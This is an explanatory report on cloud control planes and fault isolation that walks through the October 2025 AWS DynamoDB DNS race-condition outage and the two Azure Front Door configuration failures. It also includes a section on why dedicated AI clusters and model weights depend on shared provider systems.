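# What large cloud outages reveal about shared control planes and the isolation of AI clusters

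## What are cloud control planes, regions and dedicated clusters?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks from a company that runs them in its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers. They also promise that one customer will not be able to see another's data, and that a breakdown in one part of the world will stay there. Large outages test the second promise because they expose the systems that supposedly separate parts of the cloud share. Those shared systems matter to AI developers, many of whom keep their most valuable files on rented hardware.

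On 20 October 2025 a fault struck Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers got errors when they tried to log in to AWS's web console to manage machines in other parts of the world. Virtual servers already running in the same Virginia data centres as the fault kept working normally, so distance from the fault evidently did not determine who was affected. AWS describes both effects in its post-incident report (its published account of the outage and its causes), *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

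### Starting one server

Engineers divide a cloud service into two parts. The control plane creates, changes, deletes and authorises cloud resources. The data plane does the service's everyday work, such as running a server. The terms come from networking, where the data plane moves packets of data through a router according to rules, and the control plane writes those rules and delivers them to the router.

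Take EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A virtual server is a share of a physical machine that behaves like a whole one, and a customer can order one with a single command. In AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article for other engineers, the company gives examples of what the control plane then does:

- It finds a physical machine with room, while respecting the customer's wishes about which servers should sit together and whether other customers may share the hardware.
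- It allocates a network interface, the server's connection to the customer's private network.
- It prepares a disk volume.
- It generates credentials, so that the new server can call other AWS services.
- It installs firewall rules.
- It stores the results in the databases of the various services involved.
- It sends the finished configuration to the physical machine and to the edge of the network.

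A launch can fail at any of these steps. Once the server is running, the data plane has much less to do, mostly routing packets and reading and writing the disk. The physical machine also keeps its own copy of the information it needs for routing, so it does not have to request it from another system. If the control plane breaks, the machine may not receive a new firewall rule, but it can still send the traffic it could send before. This explains part of the October puzzle. New server launches in Virginia failed that day because they depended on systems that had stopped working, while existing servers did not need those systems.

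### Zones, regions, partitions and the services that cross them

*AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024; first published in 2022) describes nested boundaries that limit how far a failure can spread. The smallest is the availability zone, which consists of one or more data centres within a region, with their own power and networking. Zones in the same region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that one flood or fire should not reach two of them but close enough to copy data between them within a few milliseconds. AWS also installs each EC2 update in different zones on different days, because a bad update can stop a data centre too.

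A region is a provider's group of data centres in one area, designed to fail separately from its other regions. Each AWS region has at least three zones. Data stored in a region stays there unless the customer copies it elsewhere. AWS's Virginia region (us-east-1) is nominally one among many, but much of this report relates to it.

AWS groups its regions into partitions, each with its own identity system. The ordinary commercial regions form one partition, the GovCloud regions for the US public sector another, and the regions in China a third. The European Sovereign Cloud was added as a separate partition in 2026, according to AWS's *Sovereign failover*. Credentials from one partition do not work in another, and AWS's tools for copying data between regions cannot copy it between partitions, so a separate partition is an obvious option for anyone who wants to depend less on Virginia. But the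 separation is incomplete. According to AWS, every GovCloud account must have a partner account in the commercial partition.

Some services are global, meaning that customers use them from many regions and those regions share the service's control plane or configuration. AWS usually puts the control plane of such a service in a single region and spreads the data plane around the world. Three kinds of global service are repeatedly involved in outages.

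The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a machine. If the record for that name is missing or wrong, nobody can reach the machine by name, even if it is working properly. AWS's DNS service, Route 53, answers queries at hundreds of sites worldwide, but customers have to change their records through a control plane in Virginia.

An identity service records which people and programs may use an account and what each may do, and checks requests against that record. The AWS identity service is called Identity and Access Management (IAM), and every operation in AWS has to pass its check.

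A content delivery network (CDN) is a group of servers in many cities that receive requests from nearby users. The servers return stored copies of pages and files when they have them, and fetch the rest from the customer's own machines. AWS's CDN is CloudFront, which has its control plane in Virginia, and Microsoft's is Azure Front Door.

Other shared parts are inside services that look regional. S3, AWS's file storage, keeps its files region by region, but the whitepaper lists about two dozen changes to the settings of a bucket (a named container for files) that depend on Virginia wherever in the commercial partition the bucket is. These include changes to encryption and access policy. Creating or deleting a bucket also depends on Virginia, because no two buckets may have the same name. So does setting up a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers, because this creates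 a DNS record. These dependencies don't affect reading or writing files in an existing bucket, so a customer in Frankfurt or Tokyo could run for years without noticing them, until it needed to make one of these changes while Virginia was down.

### Static stability

AWS addresses this arrangement with a design principle called static stability, the ability to keep working in the existing state while a dependency is down. The standard example is a running server, which, according to the whitepaper, can keep running, and even reboot, without a control plane.

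The principle rests on AWS's claim that control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes, because control planes combine workflows, business logic and databases, while data planes have fewer components. AWS bases this claim on complexity rather than a count of failures, but it is plausible, and the October outage fits it. If it is right, an emergency plan should not depend on a control plane at all, since the control plane may be what has broken.

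Customers can apply the same idea by paying for spare servers. Suppose a website needs six servers and runs two in each of three zones. If a zone fails, four remain, and the owner has to launch two more just when other customers in the region are probably trying to do the same. The statically stable version runs three servers in each zone from the start. If a zone fails, six remain and no launches are needed, but the owner always pays for nine servers, 50% more than the site needs.

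For emergency access to accounts, the whitepaper recommends a "break-glass" user, an administrator login that the customer creates in advance with full permissions and locks in a vault. Creating the user or adding its permissions during the emergency would make the recovery plan depend on the IAM control plane.

### How AWS lays out its identity service

"Authorise" can mean deciding who may do what, or checking each request against that decision. In IAM, for example, AWS assigns the deciding to the control plane and the checking to the data plane.

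IAM has one control plane for all commercial regions, located in Virginia. When an administrator in any of those regions adds a user or withdraws a permission, the change goes to that control plane first. IAM then sends it to a data plane in every region the customer has enabled. Each data plane is "essentially a read-only replica" of the control plane's configuration data, according to AWS's current IAM guide. It runs independently of the others, spans at least three zones, and checks requests made in its own region.

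The guide also sets out what happens when the network between regions fails:

| Action in a region that has lost contact | Still possible? |
|---|---|
| Use a long-term access key | Yes, indefinitely |
| Obtain new temporary credentials from the region's own address | Yes, for at least 24 hours |
| Add, change or remove users and permissions | Possibly not |
| Sign in to the web console | Perhaps, through a regional address |

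This is static stability applied to permissions. It weakens security, because a recently revoked permission may keep working in a region that has not yet received the change.

On this design, customers outside Virginia ought to have been fine in October 2025. Their regional replicas could, by design, go on checking requests. But before a person can send any requests from the console, that person has to sign in, and AWS reports errors for customers whose company logins went through the address signin.aws.amazon.com. The whitepaper had placed that default sign-in address in Virginia, and advised customers to set up regional ones instead. So the other half of the puzzle comes down to a front door. (The root credential, the master login of an account, gave errors as well.)

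AWS has since made some of these services less dependent on one region, but the single IAM control plane has not moved. The whitepaper describes requests for temporary credentials as going to Virginia by default. AWS now handles requests to that default address in the region they come from, except in regions that customers must opt in to. The whitepaper also describes IAM Identity Center, the single sign-on service for a company's staff, as confined to one region, but AWS (2026) announced in February 2026 that customers can replicate it to others.

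### Dedicated clusters and model weights

A dedicated cluster is AI computing hardware that a cloud provider operates for one customer's exclusive use. Other customers may still share the systems that manage it. With AWS Outposts, an older product for general computing, AWS installs and manages racks of its own equipment in the customer's building, but the control planes for the services on those racks remain in the nearest suitable AWS region (the "parent" region). AWS AI Factories is a more recent product for running AI on customers' premises. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers can use it to run Anthropic's model Claude in their own data centres. Little is public about how the largest AI developers' clusters connect to their providers' control planes.

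These clusters are worth attacking because they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights appeal to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief who copies the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

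Theft of a model's weights is a concern for more than financial reasons. Developers build many of their safeguards into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone with a copy can remove those safeguards and pass the model on. It also warns that a rival country could make up years of technological disadvantage by theft.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model's weights with the know-how behind it, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object, which helps the defender because an organisation can keep them on a few secured servers. Their safety then depends heavily on those servers and on whatever can control them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, weights are easier to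 protect during training because it tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving the finished model to millions of users spreads the same weights over rented chips and shared data centres.

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but RAND had counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. The defences are not especially strong either. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used RAND's five-level scale, on which each higher level requires protection against a stronger class of attacker. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places both companies at or just below level three, while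 *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below it.

### Two meanings of isolation

People who run data centres usually use "isolation" to mean fault isolation, a boundary that stops failures from spreading. Security teams use it to mean security isolation, a boundary that stops an intruder on one side from reading or changing what is on the other. Availability zones provide fault isolation, but a single administrator's login often gives access to machines in all of them.

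Dependence has a similar double meaning. A has an availability dependence on B if A stops or degrades when B fails. A has an authority dependence on B if whoever controls B can read A's data, change its code or settings, or grant access to it. An outage is direct evidence only of an availability dependence, and the question for AI clusters is how often an authority dependence comes with it. Either can exist without the other. A data centre without backup power has an availability dependence on the electricity company, which can black it out but cannot read its files. A system has an authority dependence on an administrator's spare key, because whoever finds the key can do whatever the administrator could, but the system keeps running if the key goes missing.

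## What failed at AWS in October 2025, and how far did it spread?

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS runs separately in each region. Customers store application data in it, and AWS builds many of its own services on it, including part of the EC2 control plane. At 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025 (02:48 on the 20th in Virginia), the DNS record for DynamoDB's main Virginia address became empty, and programs could no longer open new connections to the database. AWS says the event ended at 14:20 the next afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours later. All times below are Pacific.

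### How the record became empty

DynamoDB spreads its traffic in each region over hundreds of load balancers. AWS has to keep changing which of them the DNS record points to as it adds capacity and hardware fails. Two programs do this automatically. The DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists the load balancers for each of the service's addresses and the share of traffic each load balancer gets. The DNS Enactor applies the newest plan by changing records in Route 53. AWS runs three Enactors in three availability zones, all doing the same work independently, so that losing a zone doesn't stop the updates.

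Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check once and then goes through the addresses one by one, which is normally quick. On 19 October, by AWS's account, the following happened:

1. One Enactor fell far behind, because it had to keep retrying its updates on several addresses.
2. The Planner went on producing plans. A second Enactor picked up a much newer one and quickly applied it to every address.
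3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main Virginia address and put its old plan there, over the newer one. Its check dated from before the delay, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan for being many generations out of date. But the old plan was now the live one, and every IP address behind DynamoDB's main address disappeared with it.

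This was a race condition, meaning that the outcome depended on which of several processes reached a step first. The next plan should have corrected the records, but the deletion had left them in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying a plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticized AWS for leaving out key details, including why the first Enactor was so slow and why the clean-up deleted what it did. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains both. An Enactor must hold a lock to change an address's records, while the others wait and try again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own team may need the Enactors when DynamoDB is down, so it keeps the lock as a text record in Route 53. One Enactor failed to get the lock several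 times in a row, and by the time it succeeded, its plan was older than the team had ever considered. The clean-up deleted records because each update builds a complete new set, and the team worried about eventually running out of records.

Howard also explained that the system got stuck because the Enactor couldn't write a rollback record. It writes one with each update, pointing to the plan that was live until then, so that an operator can return to it. After the deletion there was no such plan, and the code couldn't handle that. An update and its rollback record must succeed or fail together, so every later update failed too.

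AWS's engineers identified the DNS record as the cause at 00:38, fifty minutes into the outage. According to Kazuya's transcript, hundreds of alarms had gone off in the responsible team alone, and the one that directly indicated the cause got lost among them. Much of the team's repair tooling also depended on a working Enactor. At 01:15, temporary fixes let some of AWS's internal services reach DynamoDB again. The record was complete at 02:25, and the empty answers stored in customers' systems had expired by 02:40.

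Having three Enactors in three zones did not help, because separate zones protect against a fire or a power cut but not against a mistake that every copy of a program shares. BTW Media argues that a fourth Enactor would not necessarily have helped either, because all of them followed the same rules about which plan may replace or delete another.

### Why it took almost twelve more hours

DynamoDB was back after less than three hours. By then other systems had lost information that they could not quickly rebuild.

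EC2 was the first of them. One of its programs manages the physical machines that host customers' virtual servers. The program holds a lease on each machine, which is a time-limited record that the machine is under its management. To renew a lease, it has to complete a check with the machine every few minutes, and the check needs DynamoDB. From 23:48 the checks failed and leases gradually ran out. EC2 won't place a new server on a machine without a lease, so customers who tried to launch one got a message that there was not enough capacity.

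When DynamoDB recovered at 02:25, the manager began renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The system was fully occupied but made no progress, which AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Its engineers tried several things before they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's hosts at 04:14, which cleared the queues. By 05:28 every machine had a lease again.

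Launches now started to succeed, but the separate system that delivers network configuration to new servers had hours of delayed changes to work through. From 06:21 its deliveries were noticeably late, so customers could get a new server that couldn't communicate with anything. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36, and AWS lifted its last limits on launches at 13:50.

The late configurations then disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer, which regularly checks whether the machines behind it respond and takes those that don't out of service. Its checking system was bringing new servers into use before their network configuration had arrived. Checks on otherwise healthy equipment therefore alternately failed and passed, and the load balancer kept removing capacity and putting it back. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic mechanism that withdraws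 a whole zone's capacity from a load balancer. Engineers switched that mechanism off at 09:36, which fixed the connection errors, and turned it back on at 14:09.

Measurements from outside AWS fit this sequence. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, saw the error rate in responses from servers in the Virginia region reach 17% at around 01:00, when DynamoDB was unreachable. Failed connections peaked at around 05:00, more than two hours after DynamoDB had recovered. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes a similar shift, from data packets lost at the edge of AWS's network in the first minutes to clear network paths but unresponsive systems an hour later.

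AWS's repairs mostly address the individual failures in this sequence. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, because all regions ran the same system and could have hit the same race condition. Howard dates the corrected version to 22 October, its first deployment to the 24th and its deployment everywhere to the 28th. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, to test the recovery from lost leases, and to throttle network changes according to the length of the queue. A longer project is to divide DynamoDB within each region into cells, each with its own address and DNS management. According to Kazuya's transcript, parts of DynamoDB already worked that way in October, but DNS management didn't.

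### What reached other regions

The table sorts the effects that AWS gives times for. Start times differ by a few minutes from service to service.

| Effect | Where | Period | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB connection errors | Virginia | 23:48–02:40 | 2 h 52 min |
| Failed server launches, or new servers without a network | Virginia | 23:48–13:50 | 14 h 2 min |
| Load balancer connection errors | Virginia | 05:30–14:09 | 8 h 39 min |
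| Errors in Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Virginia | 23:51–14:15 | 14 h 24 min |
| Failed launches of containers (packaged programs) | Virginia | 23:45–14:20 | 14 h 35 min |
| Faults in Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, with a partial recovery in between | Virginia | 23:56–13:20 | 13 h 24 min |
| Errors when requesting temporary credentials | Virginia | 23:51–01:19 and 08:31–09:59 | 1 h 28 min each time |
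| Failed queries in Redshift, a database for analysing large amounts of data | Virginia | 23:47–02:21 | 2 h 34 min |
| Failed Redshift queries by IAM users | All regions | 23:47–01:20 | 1 h 33 min |
| Failed console sign-in with the root credential or through the default address | Other regions | 23:51–01:25 | 1 h 34 min |
| Delayed copying between Virginia and other regions in DynamoDB global tables | Regions with a copy | 23:48–02:32 | 2 h 44 min |
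| No access to support cases | All customers | 23:48–02:40 | 2 h 52 min |

The problems in the last four rows all ended within three hours. The Redshift and sign-in problems ended within minutes of the temporary fix at 01:15, before AWS had restored the DNS record. They evidently came from internal services that needed DynamoDB directly and recovered once they could reach it. The long part of the outage came from problems with leases, network configurations and load balancers in Virginia, and AWS reports no effect from those on other regions.

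On the day of the outage, AWS warned that "IAM updates" might also be failing, according to a notice reproduced by The Stack. Such failures would be expected because IAM's only control plane for the commercial regions is in Virginia, but AWS's later report gives no times for them. The second bout of credential errors began at 08:31, well outside the three hours. AWS reports these errors only for Virginia, but it sends requests from opt-in regions there if they use the default address for temporary credentials, so some customers in those regions probably got the same errors that morning.

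The AWS Support Center locked out legitimate customers during the October 2025 outage, even though it switched to another region as designed. AWS had promised a support system that would run in several regions after an earlier Virginia outage, in December 2021. But the Support Center also relied on a subsystem with information about customers' accounts. AWS had designed the Support Center to carry on if that subsystem didn't respond, but the lockout happened because the subsystem responded with invalid data.

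EC2 servers that were already running did not fail. Customers with global tables (DynamoDB tables with copies in several regions) could still read and write the copies outside Virginia. Redshift customers outside Virginia who logged in with accounts local to their database saw no disruption. According to Howard, Route 53 also worked normally and had carried out bad instructions from DynamoDB's team.

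AWS calls the running servers "healthy", but they were of little use to an application that kept its data in DynamoDB, or whose visitors came in through a load balancer that had withdrawn most of its capacity. Availability figures, by contrast, can overstate the disruption. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability over the preceding year at 99.84%. The remaining 0.16% is 14 hours, so the figure apparently counts the entire event as downtime, although a customer with a few servers and no need to change anything may have had none.

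Redshift in Virginia is a partial exception to the rule that existing resources survive. The machines in a Redshift cluster use credentials that expire. When these couldn't be refreshed, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 couldn't supply new ones, so the cluster became unavailable. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 04:05 on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

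### Was it a global control plane failure?

A popular explanation of the outage is that AWS's worldwide control systems depend on DynamoDB in Virginia and failed when it did. In the version given by Akamai, which competes with AWS in content delivery, the outage spread so widely because internal authentication systems, orchestration tools and global endpoints all depended indirectly on DynamoDB.

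The component that failed was a control plane in the sense that it controlled where DynamoDB's address pointed, but it did so only for the Virginia region. Its counterparts in other regions ran the same code and did not fail. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, describes the errors as cascading across the whole Virginia region, and most of the table supports that description.

The explanation is partly right about IAM. AWS refers to IAM's "impairment" during the first hour and a half, so a control plane that serves all the commercial regions was affected because it was in the region where the fault occurred. If Howard's account is correct, the explanation is wrong about Route 53, whose control plane is also in Virginia. The IAM trouble also did not stop regions from checking permissions, which they do against their own copies. If it had, customers in Frankfurt and Tokyo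 would have reported requests failing across nearly every service, but AWS reports a failed login page and one faulty database product.

The failure spread beyond its region through a few paths, which AWS closed fairly quickly. This does not explain why so many people far from Virginia spent the day without services they relied on.

### Customers in Virginia and systems that share it

The outage probably affected users around the world mostly because the services they used ran in Virginia. Doug Madory of Kentik, a network analysis company, told Fortune (2025) that the region handles "orders of magnitude" more data than the nearest AWS region, in Ohio, and that many customers choose it regardless of where they are. Someone in Paris can lose access to an American messaging service because of a fault in Virginia, even if no AWS system in Europe is involved. ThousandEyes lists Slack, Atlassian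 and Snapchat among the affected services.

TechnologyChecker's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) Statistics* (2026) measures this concentration using Cloudflare's counts of the requests that its network passes on to websites' own servers. In the third quarter of 2025, just before the outage, 39.5% of the requests to AWS went to Virginia. A year later the provisional figure was 44.2%, and TechnologyChecker's *How Much of the Internet Runs on AWS?* (2026) gives almost the same figure for August 2026. These figures show no sign that the outage drove customers out of the region. AWS's share of requests to the large cloud providers fell over that year from 60.8% to 55.3%, but multiplying the two percentages gives Virginia about 24% of all those requests both before and after, so the decline was in AWS's other regions. The counts cover only sites that use Cloudflare, and they count requests rather than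 customers, but they are the best public measure of how much cloud use is concentrated in one region.

AWS's own record is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. AWS has published reports on 18 large events since 2011, and 11 of the reports have its eastern US region in the title. But AWS publishes a report only when an event broadly affects customers, so the region with the most customers would lead the list even if it failed no more often than the others.

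There is no comparable measure of the coupling between regions. AWS gives the durations in the table but not the number of people outside Virginia who could not sign in or run a query, and Cloudflare's error rates cover only servers inside the region. The effects inside and outside Virginia can therefore be compared only by how long they lasted. The last cross-region effect with known times ended at 02:40, and the failures reported during the remaining 80% of the event were all in Virginia. Those failures fell in the American working day, whereas the first three hours were the middle of the night in America and morning in Europe.

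The later hours of the outage mattered a great deal for Buildkite, which customers use to build and test software. According to BTW Media's summary of the company's review, Buildkite was stable at first but slowed down hours after the original fault, when American business traffic picked up and it could not launch the extra servers it needed. It paused its own deployments and moved load onto spare capacity that was already running. Buildkite's availability depended on the EC2 control plane in one region, which can explain the slowdown without a worldwide failure.

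Commentators tend to treat the two causes as one. ThousandEyes concludes that regional failures can have global impact through service dependencies, in which it includes both shared coordination services and applications that make calls to Virginia. Forrester's *The AWS US-East Outage* does separate the concentration of companies in a single region from what it calls logical dependencies across the platform. The difference matters because a customer can move its servers out of Virginia, or keep a second set running elsewhere, but can't move IAM's control plane.

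### What AWS had documented

Customers could have learned about much of this coupling from AWS's whitepaper on fault isolation, first published in November 2022, which lists the global services and where their control planes are. The table gives the main services listed for the commercial partition, with details from AWS's *Appendix A* on what stops working when some of them fail.

| Service or operation | Control plane in | What an outage there can block |
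|---|---|---|
| IAM | Virginia | Adding or changing users and permissions |
| Organizations, which manages groups of accounts | Virginia | Creating accounts, changing company-wide policies |
| Account Management | Virginia | Opening or closing accounts, changing contact details |
| Route 53, public and private | Virginia | Changing DNS records |
| CloudFront, with its certificates and web firewall | Virginia | Changing how a site is delivered and protected |
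| Shield Advanced, against floods of hostile traffic | Virginia | Changing that protection |
| Global Accelerator, which steers traffic over AWS's network | Oregon | Changing the steering |
| Network Manager | Oregon | Central changes to a company's networks |
| Application Recovery Controller, for switching traffic between regions | Oregon | Setting up the switches, though not using them |
| New load balancers, managed databases and Kubernetes clusters in any region | Virginia, through Route 53 | Creating them |
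| Creating S3 buckets and changing many of their settings | Virginia | Those changes |

The whitepaper also covers the default sign-in address, so the most conspicuous cross-region effect of October 2025 had been in AWS's public documentation for almost three years, as had the failing IAM updates. The replication lag needed no documentation, since a customer who keeps a copy of a table in Virginia presumably knows it is there.

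The Redshift failure isn't covered by any of the whitepaper's lists, and AWS calls it a defect. When an IAM user ran a query, Redshift in every region called an IAM interface in Virginia to look up the user's groups. AWS defines all of IAM's public interfaces as part of the control plane, so Redshift apparently depended on a distant control plane for everyday work. The whitepaper advises customers not to rely on one in an emergency. A company with its Redshift cluster and data in Frankfurt and its staff in Germany could have followed all of AWS's advice and still been unable to run queries that morning. It had no obvious way to find the dependency, because the call was between AWS's own systems.

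An earlier outage had hinted at this dependency. AWS reported that trouble with temporary credentials caused Redshift login failures in December 2021. The cause was different but the result was similar, and customers could infer from it that Redshift logins depended on shared identity services, but not that a cluster on another continent would look up group membership in Virginia.

The lists also omit the account subsystem behind the Support Center. AWS knew about this dependence, because it had built a way to bypass the subsystem, but it had not foreseen that the subsystem would return wrong responses.

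The dependences were therefore hidden in different ways. Customers could have read about the sign-in dependence, but the default setting exposed those who didn't. The Redshift dependence was not in anything customers could read, and perhaps most of AWS didn't know about it either. Customers can't rule out others like it. AWS warns in the whitepaper that the list of services relying on Route 53's control plane is not exhaustive. Its later customer guide, *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1*, repeats much of the whitepaper's list and doesn't mention Redshift.

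## How did configuration errors take down Azure Front Door worldwide?

On 29 October 2025, nine days after the AWS outage, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's cloud content delivery network, failed worldwide for more than eight hours. An earlier failure on 9 October had mainly affected Europe and Africa. The AWS fault stayed largely in one region, but Front Door isn't divided into regions in that way, because Microsoft copies every customer's settings to edge servers all over the world. Both Front Door failures started with changes customers had made to those settings. All times below are UTC.

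### How a change reaches the edge

Front Door runs on edge sites, locations where Microsoft has several servers. These servers deliver pages and apply each website owner's firewall and routing rules. Front Door has more than 210 edge sites, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's account of the two outages. Hundreds of thousands of customers share these sites.

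Microsoft also uses Front Door for its own services. It first built this kind of infrastructure for Bing, Office, Skype and Azure, according to its *Announcing public preview of Azure Front Door Service*. In October 2025, the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their cloud resources, was behind Front Door.

Front Door is well protected against broken equipment. If a server, a rack or a whole site stops responding, others handle its traffic, and a second ring of sites can absorb traffic from a larger regional failure. This protection doesn't help much if the replacement servers have loaded the same bad settings.

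Microsoft rolls out different kinds of changes to these servers at very different speeds. New versions of Front Door's own software go out over two to three weeks. Security data, such as lists of suspicious IP addresses, goes out daily, with more than 12 hours of observation during the rollout. Customers' settings used to reach the whole world in five to ten minutes, a speed that Tiwari and colleagues describe as normal for the industry.

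Suppose the owner of an online shop adds a rule that sends some visitors to a different server. In October 2025 the change took this route:

1. The control plane accepted the rule from the portal or from the owner's software and translated it into metadata for the edge servers.
2. A safeguard called ConfigShield released the metadata to a few "canary" sites first and then to larger and larger groups.
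3. On each edge server, a translator program converted the metadata into a compact file, with references to the shop's firewall rules, certificates and signing secrets.
4. The server's master process loaded the file and passed it to the worker processes, which handle visitors' requests.
5. The server reported success. If errors and delays stayed within strict limits, ConfigShield moved on to the next group.
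6. The master process later freed the memory that old files had occupied.
7. Once the rollout had finished everywhere, the system saved the result as the last known good configuration, for automatic rollback.

The master process managed all the workers on its server, and if it crashed, they stopped too. It crashed on 9 October while loading new settings and on 29 October while clearing away old ones.

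### 9 October: engineers bypassed the safeguard

On 7 October a customer's change triggered a defect in the control plane, which produced metadata that the edge servers couldn't process. ConfigShield blocked the metadata, but it remained stuck in the system. Two days later, engineers tried to remove it by hand. Their clean-up bypassed ConfigShield, so the metadata spread to the next group of sites and crashed servers in some of them. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that availability fell by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

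According to a copy of Microsoft's timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the clean-up began at 07:30, the first customers were affected at 07:50, and the failure peaked at 09:15. At 09:04, engineers traced the crashes to a bug in the edge software that Microsoft had already identified. Nothing appeared on the public status page until 10:01, more than two hours after the first errors. Availability returned to normal at 12:50, but some customers had slow connections until later in the afternoon.

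Outside measurements agree fairly well. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the failure between about 07:40 and 13:10. Its later analysis of the 29 October outage, which has the same title and year, says the earlier failure hit about 26% of Front Door's infrastructure in the affected regions. That is well above Microsoft's percentages, perhaps because healthy servers took over some of the traffic from those that had crashed.

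The staged rollout limited the damage even after the engineers bypassed its checks, because the metadata reached only a subset of sites.

The Azure portal then failed a second time that day, for a different reason. At 11:59 engineers had rerouted some of its traffic around Front Door. At 19:39, with Front Door healthy again, they began moving all of it back, and four minutes later the portal started to fail. According to a second *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), engineers took until 20:30 to confirm that the move was responsible. The main portal recovered at 21:30 and the last of the other management portals at 23:59. A recovery plan that routes traffic around a shared system therefore also needs to cover moving the traffic back, since that step can fail too.

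### 29 October: the crash came after the checks

The second Front Door outage began with a different sequence of customer changes. Two versions of the control plane processed the changes between them and produced metadata that the edge software couldn't handle correctly. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a Front Door customer's summary of Microsoft's final review, describes the changes as valid. Because Microsoft takes weeks to roll out new software, two versions of the control plane presumably often run side by side. Tests of either version alone could easily miss a fault that occurs only when both are involved.

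This time the edge servers loaded the metadata and reported success. ConfigShield found no errors, so it released the metadata group by group until it had reached the whole world. The delayed clean-up, which ran after ConfigShield's checks, then crashed master processes across the network. The master process counts the remaining references to each file so that it can free the memory once nothing needs the file, and the new metadata exposed a bug in this counting.

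Microsoft initially blamed a software defect that had let the change bypass its safety checks, according to a statement The Stack quoted on 30 October. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* repeats this explanation. By December, Tiwari and colleagues were reporting that the metadata had passed the checks. The revision matters for the repairs because closing a bypass would have prevented the first October failure but not the second.

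Because the rollout passed the checks, the system treated it as a success and saved the new state as the last known good configuration. The copy meant for recovery now contained the metadata that was crashing Front Door. An automatic rollback to that copy would have brought the fault back, so the "last known good" configuration that engineers began to deploy at 17:40 must have been an older or a corrected one. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier saved version.

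A stored copy of the last known good configuration is much more useful when the configuration itself isn't at fault. On 30 September 2026, an overloaded control plane left some of Azure's network gateways unable to fetch their settings after an update. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the gateways tried for about 30 minutes, then applied the last known good configurations they had stored locally and reconnected. Those configurations were sound, and the gateways had only lost their connection to the system that supplied them.

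The same distinction shows a limit of static stability. AWS's running servers kept working on 20 October because they needed nothing new from the control plane. Front Door's edge servers already had their settings, so they could probably have kept working through a control plane outage too. They failed because their control plane was still running and sent them a harmful configuration.

### Why the outage lasted over eight hours

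Cambrionix gives the official duration as 15:41 to 00:05, or 8 hours and 24 minutes. Engineers took almost two hours to decide to roll back. According to InfoQ's timeline, they blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30 and started deploying the replacement configuration ten minutes later. Centrilogic, a hosting company that passed on Microsoft's notices to its customers, reported in *Azure Front Door* (2025) that the deployment had finished by 19:24. Many servers still had to load the correct settings, and full recovery took more than four and a half hours longer.

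A crashed worker process normally restarts in under a second. A crashed master process took about an hour to recover, even with a local cache of already translated files, because the server loaded the settings of a great many customers before it began to serve anyone. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 October a defect in the recovery process invalidated this cache. The translator program had to fetch and convert hundreds of thousands of customers' settings again, which took about four and a half hours. Each customer's settings took less than a tenth of a second on average, but every worker on the server had to wait for all of them.

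Manual recovery of the servers began at 18:45. Four and a half hours later would be 23:15, five minutes before the time Microsoft forecast in the notices Centrilogic passed on. If the cache had survived, the outage might have been about three hours shorter.

Microsoft already knew that recovery was too slow before the second outage, which came less than three weeks after the first. In its preliminary review of the 9 October failure, quoted in Boltrics' *Intermittent issues in Business Central and scanning*, Microsoft had promised faster recovery of the edge servers by March 2026.

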